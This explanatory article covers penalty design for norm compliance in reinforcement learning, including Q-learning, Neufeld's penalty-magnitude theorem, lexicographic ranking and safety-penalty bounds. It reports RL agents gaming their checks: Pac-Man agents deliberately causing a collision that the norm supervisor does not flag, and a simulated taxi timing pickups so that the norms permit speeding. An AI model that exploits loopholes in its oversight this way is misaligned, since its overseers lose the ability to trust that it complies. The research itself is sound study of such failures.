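# How the size of a penalty affects whether a reinforcement-learning agent learns to comply with norms

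## What does it mean to penalise an agent for breaking a norm?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most points. A designer sets the rule for awarding points, and the agent learns to do whatever raises its total, even if the designer would object. For example, it may learn to run red lights if saving time earns points. One common remedy is to penalise the agent by deducting points whenever it breaks a norm. The penalty can be too small to change the agent's behaviour, or so large that the agent stops doing useful work.

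### Rewards, policies and Q-values

At each step the agent is in some state, such as a courier's position on a map and the parcels in its van, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which may be negative. The task reward is the points the agent earns for its own goal, apart from any norm. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

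To compare policies a designer needs one number for a whole course of events. That number is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 received three steps from now counts for 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3. Delay shrinks penalties in the same way. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

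The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action in a given state and then following a given policy. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the Q-value for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest estimate in the next state. If the estimates for the optimal policy were all correct, the agent could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest estimate, but during training most of them are inaccurate.

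### What kind of rule a norm is

A norm describes how an agent ought to behave. An obligation requires something, while a prohibition forbids something and is usually treated by logicians as an obligation not to do it. In most of this literature, a permission is an exception to an obligation or prohibition. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a driver who may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Without the permission, the right turn would be a violation.

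A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when the agent has broken another norm. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if it is not full, the agent ought to place an order. Logicians have had trouble with such norms. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) explains that standard deontic logic (the logic of obligation) only separates perfect worlds from all others. A world with a half-empty cabinet is imperfect whether or not anybody orders supplies, so the logic cannot rank the world with an order above the one without.

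Penalising an agent for breaking a norm assumes that the agent *can* break it. A courier can drive down a street closed to traffic, but no action takes it through a wall, so there is nothing to discourage in that case. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, describe norms as defining ideal behaviour, which may differ from actual behaviour. Mathematically, a physical limit is part of the rules for how one state follows another. A norm does not change those rules, so it has to influence the agent in some other way, usually through the reward.

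### Why penalties, and where they go

A designer could instead try to prevent violations by adding a filter that removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. Neufeld tested this on a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player can earn extra points by eating a ghost and the norm forbids it. An agent trained without any norm ate 0.85 ghosts per game and won 68.5% of its games. With a filter added only at play time it ate none, but its wins fell to 46.6% and its average score from 442 to 25, because it had never learnt to play well without eating ghosts. Neufeld compares it to a car that has to turn back at a private road because it did not know in advance to plan a different route. Agents trained with a penalty for eating ghosts won 82% of their games but still ate 0.14 ghosts per game, and the best results came from combining the penalty with the filter.

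Rewarding an agent for complying with a norm is not equivalent to penalising it for violations. Most norms apply only in certain situations, and an agent outside those situations counts as complying. It therefore receives the reward at every step and can collect more by taking longer to finish its task. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show this with a simulated merchant who gathers goods for market and may not cut wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, no reward per compliant step works, because it would have to exceed about 103 points to make leaving the wood alone worthwhile, but stay under about 60 points to keep the merchant from lingering in a bandit-infested area to collect rewards instead of finishing its trip.

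Their normative restraining bolt therefore reverses the scheme. It tracks violation conditions written in temporal logic (a logic for statements about the order of events) and subtracts a set penalty when the agent's behaviour meets one. It can express the kinds of norm described above. For a prohibition on cutting wood with an exception for a merchant who carries none, the bolt subtracts 100 points for cutting and gives them back when the exception applies. The trained merchant cuts wood exactly once. A contrary-to-duty obligation needs two penalties. The merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and a further 120 for failing to hand over the goods if bandits attack there. A merchant who avoids the area therefore loses nothing, one who enters and surrenders the goods loses 5, and one who enters and refuses loses 125. Standard deontic logic lacks this grading. (The second penalty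 is presumably so much heavier because handing over the goods loses the merchant the sale.) When the map forced the merchant through one dangerous area but let it avoid another, the trained agent surrendered its goods in the first and went around the second.

The restraining bolt subtracts the penalty directly from the task reward. The alternative is to score violations as a separate objective. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), for instance, evaluates compliance with a function that returns 0 or −1 and leaves the task reward unchanged. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* that subtracting penalties gives the same total as linear scalarisation, a weighted sum of the objectives in which the task reward has weight 1 and each norm's violation score is weighted by the size of its penalty. With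 separate scores, however, a designer can switch a norm off by setting its weight to zero, without retraining the agent. The designer can also rank the objectives instead of adding them, and then doesn't need to decide how much task reward a violation is worth.

### A courier with a shortcut

The simplest case needs only one decision. A courier can deliver a parcel by a forbidden shortcut and earn 10 points, or by the legal route and earn 6. (The legal route is slower, and the customer pays less.) The temptation, the extra return from breaking the norm, is 4. Now let a penalty of size p follow every use of the shortcut, with certainty and at once. The Q-values are then

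Q(shortcut) = 10 − p
Q(legal route) = 6

and the legal route is better exactly when p is greater than 4. With p at 3 the shortcut still yields 7, so the optimal policy takes it every time and pays. The penalty has become a price, and a price worth paying. With p at 4 the routes tie, and an optimal policy may use either. With p at 4.01 only the legal route is optimal.

The courier's compliance threshold is therefore 4. A compliance threshold is the smallest penalty above which every optimal policy complies wherever compliance is possible. Raising p from 4.01 to 4,000 does not change the courier's optimal policy. Neither does treating violations as a separate objective and adding the weighted scores. The shortcut then scores 10 on the task and −1 on the norm, while the legal route scores 6 and 0. With a weight of p on the norm, the comparison is still between 10 − p and 6.

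This example leaves out almost everything that makes real cases harder. The punishment might come late, or only sometimes. The courier might face several norms, or every route might carry some risk of a violation. The simple arithmetic is still useful, because the harder cases mostly change what goes into the 10, the 6 or the p.

### The best policy and the trained one

We can calculate whether the optimal policy complies, but a trained agent may not learn that policy. Suppose the courier's penalty p is 5, which is above the threshold, so that the shortcut is worth 5 and the legal route 6. The agent uses Q-learning, starts with both estimates at zero, and moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards what it observes. If it happens to try the shortcut first, that estimate rises to 0.5 while the estimate for the legal route stays at zero. An agent that always takes the action with the higher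 estimate will then keep using the shortcut, whose estimate climbs towards 5, and will never learn that the legal route is worth 6. To learn this, it has to explore, for example by occasionally choosing an action at random.

If p is 12 instead, the agent's first shortcut gives a reward of −2. Its estimate of the shortcut's value drops below zero, so it tries the legal route on the next delivery. Penalties of 5 and 12 lead to the same optimal policy but a different course of learning. A claim about penalty size can therefore be true of optimal policies but false of trained agents, or vice versa.

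The gap can be very large. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler trained agents on a bigger Pac-Man game under two conflicting norms. One forbids eating ghosts. The other takes priority and requires the player to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. They trained agents with deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate Q-values with a neural network, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy itself in small steps. Both algorithms used the same penalties and 20 million training steps.

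| Result per game, averaged over 20 trained policies | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of the duty to eat a ghost in time | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Violations of the ban on eating ghosts | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| Games won | 18% | 82% |

An optimal policy depends on the game, the penalties and the discount factor, not on the algorithm used to find it. At least one of these groups of agents must therefore have ended up far from optimal. The DQN agents are the most likely, since they broke the more important norm ten times as often and lost most of their games. However, the experimenters had chosen these penalties based on how PPO performed with them, which may have put DQN at a disadvantage.

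The bottom row of the table concerns whether the agent still does its job. A courier can obey every traffic rule by never leaving the depot. This is not a danger in the simple example, because the legal route earns 6 and staying put earns nothing, however large the penalty on the shortcut. But if the task reward is removed and only the penalty remains, the depot and the legal route both score zero, so the courier has no reason to leave. *RLVP* (2026) reports a controlled experiment of this kind, in which training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero on every seed (each repetition with a different random start). The same thing can happen with the task reward in place if every trip carries some risk of a violation. Neufeld and colleagues describe a self-driving car that stays in the garage because its first priority is to avoid collisions. A useful penalty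 is above the compliance threshold and below the size at which the agent abandons its legitimate task.

### How designers came to guess the number

Finding the courier's threshold took one subtraction because the value of each route was known in advance. In most applications, nobody knows those values before training, and working them out is a large part of the purpose of training. So designers guess a penalty, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the penalty.

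Tuning rewards by trial and error is widespread. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed published work on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and asked authors how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had tuned the weights or revised the terms by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan acknowledge that they also used trial and error to choose the penalties of 5, 100 and 120 in the merchant experiments. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a sweep over four sizes of safety penalty for a therapy chatbot. With no penalty, the rate of safety violations was 0.43. The two largest penalties, 0.2 and 1.0,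 often destabilised training. The designers settled on 0.1, which kept violations low without giving up the gains in therapeutic skill.

This is a fairly reasonable way to work. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, found that quite a wide range of reward weights gave good results, although the agent failed its task when the weight on effort was too large. Tuning is sometimes harder. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) cites earlier work in which people struggled to tune as few as four reward weights, even in very small environments.

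A more serious problem is that tuning by observation shows only how trained agents behave. A designer who raises p until the violations stop has learnt that one algorithm, trained for a particular length of time, complies at that p. Booth and colleagues tested how well such results carry over to other training setups. They ranked thousands of reward functions for a small grid game by how well agents learnt from them, then changed the algorithm, its learning rate or the discount factor, and found that the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old.

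They also asked 30 experts to write a reward function for the game, and 53% produced one whose optimal policy was not the behaviour they had in mind. The experts tended to judge each situation separately, whereas the agent maximises a sum over time. A penalty can therefore look severe next to the single action it punishes but still be small next to all the reward the agent collects along the way. Knox and colleagues found this error in published work on driving. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked, and seven of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate the totals gave the crash the higher score.

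## Can the size of the penalty be irrelevant?

How much the size of a penalty matters depends on how the agent combines violations with its task reward. If size made no difference, designers could avoid the laborious process of choosing a penalty by trial and error. Neufeld claimed in 2022 that this was true of a method called norm-guided reinforcement learning, described in the abstract as effective "regardless of the magnitude of the punishment we assign". The short proof behind the claim is sound, but it covers less than the abstract suggests, because it doesn't remove this dependence on how violations and reward are combined.

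### What Neufeld proved

Norm-guided reinforcement learning scores violations separately from the task. The score comes from what Neufeld calls a non-compliance function:

R(s, a) = −p if the norms forbid action a in state s
R(s, a) = 0 otherwise

A program called the normative supervisor works out which line applies. At each step it translates the current state and the norms into a logic that allows for exceptions, and a theorem prover tries to derive a prohibition on the action. The norms don't have to mention the action directly. In the Pac-Man test, the only duty is to be benevolent. Under two further rules, eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. The prover therefore derives that the player may not eat the ghost.

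The violation value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of these penalties. Neufeld calls a policy *ethical* if no other policy has a higher violation value from any state. An *ethical-optimal* policy also earns the most task reward among the ethical policies. An ethical policy can still violate norms. If every route to the customer involves breaking some norm, the courier's policy is ethical as long as it keeps the total discounted penalty as small as possible.

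Since every violation costs the same amount, p can come outside the sum:

V(π) = −p × D(π)

Here D(π) is the expected number of violations under policy π, with later violations discounted. Changing the penalty from p to p′ therefore multiplies every policy's violation value by the same positive number, p′/p. This is Neufeld's Lemma 3.1. Theorem 3.2 follows because this multiplication can't change which value is highest. Suppose the courier has three routes, with zero, one and two violations. A penalty of 1 gives them violation values of 0, −1 and −2, and a penalty of 50 gives them 0, −50 and −100. The route without violations is best in both cases.

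So a policy that is ethical for one penalty is ethical for every penalty. The ethical-optimal policies also stay the same, because identifying them only requires comparing the task rewards of the ethical policies. However, the theorem does not involve the task reward. It shows which policies count as ethical, but not whether an agent that can profit from a violation will follow one.

The discount factor, unlike the penalty, can change which policies are ethical. With γ at 0.9, two violations seven steps from now count for 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, which is less than one violation now. An ethical policy would therefore commit the two later violations to avoid the immediate one, and changing the penalty p does not affect this. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* recommends leaving violations undiscounted when episodes have limited length, so that distant but inevitable violations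 keep their full weight.

### Ranking violations or adding them

Neufeld trained two kinds of norm-guided agent. One uses thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, which is based on a lexicographic ordering: a lower-ranked objective counts only between actions that are equal on the higher-ranked ones. The agent keeps one set of Q-values for violations and another for the task. To choose an action, it goes through three steps:

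1. It caps each violation value at a threshold, so that all values above the threshold count as equal.
2. It keeps only the actions with the highest capped violation value.
3. Among those, it takes the action with the highest task value.

Neufeld sets the threshold to 0. Violation values never exceed 0, so the cap has no effect and the agent always minimises violations first.

For the courier, the shortcut has a violation value of −p and the legal route has a value of 0. The agent takes the legal route whether p is 4,000 or 0.01, and would do so even if the customer paid ten million points for using the shortcut. The compliance threshold has dropped from 4 to zero, so any positive penalty is enough, and Neufeld's claim is true for this agent.

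The theorem is about optimal policies, but for a simple ranked agent the reasoning extends to training. Suppose the agent keeps its violation estimates in a table, starts them all at zero, and explores by acting at random a fixed share of the time. Each Q-learning update is a weighted sum of a penalty and earlier estimates. If the penalty is fifty times as large, every estimate is fifty times as large at every stage of training, and the order of the actions never changes. Given the same random draws, the agent takes exactly the same actions throughout. (Neural networks generally break this pattern, because larger errors can cause larger and less stable changes to the network.)

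The other agent uses linear scalarisation, with a weight of w on the violation value, and maximises the total:

total = task value − w × p × D

The courier complies when w × p is greater than the temptation of 4, so only the product of w and p matters here. The weight has to be above 4 if the penalty is 1, above 40 if the penalty is 0.1, and above 0.08 if the penalty is 50. If the penalty is 1 and the weight is 3, the legal route is still the only ethical policy, as the theorem requires, but the courier takes the shortcut because 10 − 3 is more than 6.

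For this agent, the size of the penalty is irrelevant only in the sense that the designer can make up for any choice of p by adjusting w. The designer still has to decide how much a violation should count against the task reward. Neufeld relies on a 2021 result by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who proved that a large enough weight exists whenever an ethical policy does and gave a method for computing it. After the theorem, Neufeld fixes the penalty at 1 for the rest of the paper and does not report which weight the scalarised agent used. In the conclusion, Neufeld describes the question of size as sidestepped, which is a better description than the one in the abstract.

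### The Pac-Man test

The Pac-Man results quoted earlier come from a game on a five-by-three grid, with eleven food pellets and one ghost that moves at random. The player gets 500 points for eating all the food and loses 500 if the ghost catches it. Each step costs 1 point. A power pellet in one corner makes the ghost edible, and eating it is worth 200 points. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it over 1,000, with and without the supervisor filtering out forbidden actions during the test games.

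| Agent | Filter during test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided, ranked or scalarised | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Plain Q-learning | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided, ranked or scalarised | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The ranked and scalarised agents share a row because their results were identical to the last digit. Neufeld concludes that they converged to the same policy. The unreported weight must therefore have been large enough to have the same effect as ranking.

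This experiment does not test whether the size of the penalty is irrelevant, because the penalty was 1 in every run. Varying it for the ranked agent would have had little point, since the results would have been the same. It would have been more informative to vary the penalty for the scalarised agent while holding the weight fixed, because the theorem gives no reason to expect that agent to behave the same way at every penalty size.

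The norm-guided agents still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. Turning on the filter cut this number to one. The filter removes only actions that the supervisor can prove to be forbidden, and it lets the agent break a norm only when no compliant action is left, so nearly all of the 142 must have been violations that the supervisor could detect and the agent could have avoided. (The remaining ghost was eaten by accident, because it collided with the player just as the player reached the power pellet, and the game makes the ghost edible before deciding who eats whom.) So neither agent had learnt an ethical policy in Neufeld's sense, even though the theory guarantees that the *optimal* policy of the ranked agent is ethical.

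The most likely explanation is too little exploration. Estimates in a Q-table usually start at zero, which is also the violation score for perfect compliance, so an action the agent has never tried in a given state looks harmless. If the other actions in that state have led to losses, the untried action also looks best for the task. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the agent hasn't received it yet.

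Neufeld (2023) identified this mechanism in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, in a related experiment that kept the filter on during training. The agents never tried the forbidden actions, so their estimates for those actions stayed at zero. When Neufeld tested them without the filter, they ate 0.478 ghosts per game and won only 54.8% of their games.

When the filter stayed on during the test games, agents with the same training still ate 0.138 ghosts per game, and the supervisor reported no violations. The agents had learnt to cause the otherwise accidental collision deliberately, because it earned them 200 points and the supervisor did not classify it as a violation. They stopped eating ghosts only when Neufeld added a rule against entering the power pellet's square and kept the filter on. A penalty triggered by this supervisor would have failed at any size, because the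 supervisor would never have imposed it.

Neufeld also tested norm-guided learning in a larger maze with two ghosts, one blue and one orange. This maze has too many states for a table, so the agent estimated Q-values from a few features of the situation, such as the number of ghosts within one step. After only 300 training games, the scalarised agent ate 0.034 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for plain Q-learning, and won about as often. This fits the explanation above. When an agent estimates values from shared features, one penalised encounter lowers its estimates for all similar situations, whereas a table has to learn about each state separately. The comparison is loose, though, because the games differ in other ways and the weights may have differed too. (The ranked agent never left its starting square, where it couldn't break any norm.)

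The features caused a different problem when Neufeld gave the agent permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The agent kept avoiding both because its features did not distinguish the ghosts by colour. After Neufeld split the feature in two, the agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. Changing the penalty would not have solved this problem either.

### Violations that are not equally bad

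Neufeld's proof depends on every violation costing the same. The paper itself gives two reasons why a designer might not want this.

One case is a conflict between norms, where one norm forbids an action and another, which takes priority, requires it. The supervisor treats an agent that performs the action as fully compliant. This is reasonable if the agent had no part in causing the conflict, as in Neufeld's example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. But if the agent got itself into the conflict, a small penalty would give it a reason to avoid such situations in future.

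The other reason is contrary-to-duty obligations. Say that a courier ought to park legally, and that if it doesn't, it ought to switch on its hazard lights. It can park legally, park illegally with the lights on, or park illegally with the lights off. The logic that Neufeld uses treats an obligation to take one action as a prohibition on all the others. Both kinds of illegal parking therefore incur the same penalty, so the courier has no incentive to use its lights.

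Neufeld suggests graded penalties for such cases. If the penalty for illegal parking is 1 with the lights on and 2 with them off, a courier that can't find a legal space will turn on its lights. Multiplying both penalties by 100 doesn't change the ranking, but lowering the second from 2 to 1 does, because it removes the reason to use the lights. So even for a ranked agent, the relative sizes of the penalties matter, and only their common scale is irrelevant. Neufeld's later work on restraining bolts uses such differences, with penalties of 5 and 120 for the merchant.

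A designer can also grade violations by counting how many norms each action breaks. Neufeld tried this in the thesis, with a supervisor that picks the least bad action when no compliant action exists. In one test, the player was trapped between two edible ghosts. When the only norm in force was the ban on eating ghosts, the supervisor rated all the player's moves as equally bad. Neufeld then added the norm that a player who does eat a ghost must do so while standing still. Moving towards either ghost now broke two norms and standing still broke one, so the supervisor recommended standing still. With this method the designer doesn't have to choose numbers, but all norms are treated as equally serious.

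### Keeping two scores in a simulated taxi

The thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* also keeps violations apart from the task reward. It combines a ranked agent with a procedure for deciding whether a norm applies. Several stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, each supply arguments in advance. For example, a ban on stopping in the road may not apply to taxis, but this exception lapses if a parking space is nearby. After each action, a program works out which arguments survive the others' attacks and returns −1 for each broken norm that still applies.

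In the thesis's worked example, a taxi in a 50 km/h zone sees a customer at the roadside, with a parking space close by.

| Action | Task value | Violation value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive to the space at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |
| Drive to the space at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

The ranked agent discards the first two actions because they involve violations, and then drives at 50 km/h. If the designer had subtracted a penalty from the task reward instead, the taxi would stop in the road unless the penalty exceeded 40.

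The thesis advises against such subtraction because, if the task reward has no upper limit, the agent may always find a reward large enough to justify a violation. This is correct, but a designer can often set an upper limit on what an agent could gain from a violation. A penalty above that limit is then enough, at least if it is immediate and certain. The thesis also considers multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, but rightly rejects this because an agent facing a negative reward would benefit from breaking a norm, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

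In simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, the ranked taxi learnt to avoid violations and still earned 77 of the 79 points available to a compliant agent. In another version of the game, which deducted no points for waiting before a pickup, it earned the maximum without any violations. Unexpectedly, it did so by waiting to collect its passenger until evening, when the norms allowed a taxi carrying a passenger to speed if it was running late. The thesis calls this norm avoidance. Since the taxi committed no violation, a penalty for violations could not have deterred it.

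### Tolerating some violations

Under strict ranking, any difference in violation value, however small, outweighs any amount of task reward. During training, such a difference may be only an estimation error. The Pinocchio thesis gives the example of two actions with estimated violation values of 0.999 and 0.998. An agent using strict ranking discards the second action even if the two are really equivalent. The thesis therefore proposes a tolerance margin δ. The agent keeps every action whose violation value is within δ of the best one, then chooses among them by task value.

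The margin makes the size of the penalty matter again. In an example from the thesis, action A has a violation value of 0 and a task value of 10, action B has −1 and 20, and action C has −0.2 and 15. Strict ranking selects A. With a margin of 0.3, the agent keeps A and C and selects C, which has the higher task value. If the penalty were 2 instead of 1, C's violation value would be −0.4, outside the margin, and the agent would select A again. The designer therefore has to choose the margin and the penalty together, as with the weight and the penalty in linear scalarisation. The thesis also mentions setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst violation values. The margin then grows in proportion to the penalty, so multiplying all the penalties by the same factor doesn't change which action the agent selects.

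Neufeld's ranked agent has the same problem if its threshold is below 0. With a threshold of −1 and a penalty of 1, the courier's two routes tie after capping, and the courier takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 2 breaks the tie, and the courier takes the legal route.

Thresholds below 0 also make learning less reliable. Ordinary Q-learning depends on the Bellman optimality equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this equation does not hold for ranked objectives with thresholds, so the method lacks Q-learning's convergence guarantee. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends the method only for problems that can tolerate small local imperfections in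 the policy.

Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with showing in 2011 that the method fails when the higher-ranked objective gives rewards along the way instead of only at the end. This matters for norms because violations usually happen along the way. The failure occurs because Q-values count future rewards but not those the agent has already received. With a threshold of 0, ignoring past violations does no harm, because the agent should minimise future violations whatever it has done before. But suppose a designer wants to allow the courier one violation per trip, and sets the threshold to −1 with a penalty of 1. After the first violation, the Q-value of committing one more is again −1, which the threshold allows, so the courier can keep committing violations for the whole trip.

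Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, in a maze where reaching the goal ranks first and avoiding bad squares second. If the agent discounts future rewards, only the final step reaches the threshold, so the agent pursues the goal and ignores the bad squares. If it does not discount them, every action that leaves the goal reachable has the full value, so the agent never needs to reach the goal. The same problem could arise if a designer ranked an obligation such as delivering urgent medicine first and rewarded the agent only on delivery.

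A proposed alternative is to adjust the policy directly, modifying each update so that it does not undo progress on higher-ranked objectives. Seven of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of test episodes when avoiding bad squares ranked first, compared with only 4 of 10 when reaching the goal ranked first.

Linear scalarisation avoids these particular problems. Tercan and Prabhu note that a weighted sum of rewards is an ordinary reward, so standard algorithms work on it without modification.

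## How large must the penalty be for a single norm?

When a designer subtracts the penalty from the task reward, the penalty has to exceed what the agent gains by breaking the norm. For the courier this gain was a single number, but in longer tasks it depends on when the rewards and penalties arrive.

Let G(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, and let D(π) be its discounted number of violations, as before. If each violation costs p, the policy's total is G(π) − p × D(π). The best compliant policy has no violations, so its total is simply its task return, G₀. A policy that breaks the norm does worse than this exactly when

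p > (G(π) − G₀) / D(π)

The right-hand side is the policy's gain per violation. The compliance threshold is the highest gain per violation that any policy can achieve, starting from any state where compliance is still possible (or zero, if no policy gains by violating the norm). For the courier, it is (10 − 6) / 1 = 4.

If there are finitely many states and actions, the threshold is always finite, because only the deterministic policies need checking and there are finitely many of them. (A policy that chooses between actions at random never gains more per violation than the best deterministic policy.) Calculating the threshold requires the returns of all these policies, which a designer rarely knows. Most of the research therefore looks for penalties that are guaranteed to exceed the threshold but can be calculated from less information.

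### Paying for compliance or charging for violations

Neufeld and colleagues compared policies in this way to show that no reward for compliance works for the merchant who may not cut wood. On their small map, the merchant starts among the bandits and passes an ore-bearing rock and a tree on its way to the market. Extracting ore or wood earns 50 points, and unloading it at the market earns another 100. The discount factor is again 0.9.

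The merchant has three policies worth considering. It can fight off the bandits and take only the ore, fight them off and take both goods, or stay put and keep trying to escape. Trying to escape never works, and the merchant loses 50 points after 15 attempts.

Suppose the designer gives the merchant a reward r for every step on which it complies. The table shows each policy's discounted totals under this scheme and under one that imposes a penalty p for cutting wood.

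| Policy | Task return | Rewards for compliance | Penalties for violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the ore | 75.37 | 6.51r | 0 |
| Take the ore and the wood | 143.04 | 5.86r | 0.66p |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.29 | 7.94r | 0 |

A merchant who cuts wood loses r on only one step. Taking only the ore is therefore better than taking both when

r > 50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.14

These two terms are the 50 points for extracting the wood and the 100 points for selling it six steps later. But the merchant must also prefer finishing its trip to staying with the bandits, where it collects the reward for more steps. This requires 75.37 + 6.51r > −10.29 + 7.94r, so r must be below 59.99.

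At r = 50, for example, the merchant finishes its trip but cuts the wood, because taking both goods is worth 436 points and taking only the ore is worth 401. At r = 110, taking only the ore is worth slightly more than taking both (792 points versus 787), but staying with the bandits is worth the most, at 863.

A penalty for cutting wood has the same lower limit, since losing p on one step has the same effect as forfeiting r on that step. It has no upper limit in this example. The merchant earns 75.37 points by taking only the ore and loses 10.29 by staying put, and neither number contains p. With a penalty of 110, taking both goods is worth 70.87, so the merchant leaves the wood alone and goes to market. It would do the same with a penalty of a million. (The penalty of 100 in the experiment described earlier was for a larger map, which has its own threshold.)

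The two schemes differ only by an extra reward of r on every step. In a task that never ends, this would add the same amount, r/(1 − γ), to the value of every policy and would not affect their ranking. It matters here because the merchant can make the episode longer. A lower discount factor would help because the extra steps at the end would count for less. With γ at 0.8, the same formulas give a lower limit of about 76 and an upper limit of about 123, so a reward of 100 would work. However, Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's main task.

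### Mistakes with delayed consequences

The merchant loses points as soon as it cuts the wood. If the penalty came only when the merchant reached the market six steps later, discounting would multiply it by γ⁶, and the threshold would rise from 103.14 to 194.08. In general, delaying the penalty by k steps divides the threshold by γᵏ.

Often the designer can't avoid a delay between the agent's mistake and the penalty. A designer can easily specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, but it is much harder to specify every combination of speed and distance at which the car can no longer stop in time. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use this example to introduce irrecoverable states, which are not yet disasters but lead to one whatever the agent does. They derive a penalty that keeps an optimal agent out of these states even if the designer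 has labelled only the disasters.

In their setup, an agent that reaches a disaster stays there forever and loses C points on every step. Every other reward lies between r_min and r_max. Once the agent has made a fatal mistake, the disaster follows within H steps. The derivation compares the best possible outcome of a fatal mistake with the worst possible outcome of staying safe:

1. After a fatal mistake, the agent can at best collect r_max for H steps and then lose C on every step. This is worth at most [r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ).
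2. An agent that stays safe collects at least r_min on every step, which is worth at least r_min / (1 − γ).
3. Staying safe is therefore always better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, C has to exceed the following values:

| Longest delay before disaster (H) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 1.87 | 0.11 |
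| 50 steps | 193 | 0.65 |
| 100 steps | 37,648 | 1.73 |

The values for γ = 0.99 look small because the agent receives the penalty on every step forever. A penalty of C per step is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), so 0.11 per step corresponds to a single penalty of about 10.6, and 1.73 per step to one of about 173. In the left-hand column, where γ = 0.9, the agent is so short-sighted that a loss 100 steps away has almost no present value, and only an enormous penalty makes up for the delay.

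The bound assumes that the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that rewards have known limits and that there is a longest delay H. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, because it covers the worst case, in which an agent earns the maximum reward on every step before a disaster and the minimum on every step if it stays safe. Few tasks are that extreme, so the actual threshold is usually lower.

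Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm based on the bound and tested it on simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one task, without hitting their head on the ground. The algorithm learns a model of the robot's movements, uses it to predict ten steps ahead, and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards observed so far. It performed about as well as or better than several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer safety violations.

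But the experiments don't confirm the bound. The true value of H for these robots is unknown, and if it were 100 instead of 10, with rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty would be too small by a factor of about 16. The theory for learned models also requires the agent to assume the worst outcome its models predict. This seemed to make the agent too cautious to explore, so Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction instead, which the proof does not cover.

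### Why a larger penalty does no harm in theory

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a closely related result for a single penalty p, applied when the agent fails. They also assume a deterministic environment and a maximum delay. They show that above some finite penalty p*, every optimal policy avoids failure wherever this is possible and collects as much task reward as any safe policy can. A policy that never fails never incurs the penalty, so raising the penalty doesn't change the value of any safe policy.

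If failure comes at most k steps after the agent has left the safe region, their formula is

p* = [R(1 − γᵏ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γᵏ

Here R is the highest reward on any step outside the safe region, and R_out is the highest reward on any step outside the region or on the step that leaves it. R_in is the lowest reward on a step that keeps the agent safe, and V_min is the return that the best safe policy earns from the worst safe starting point.

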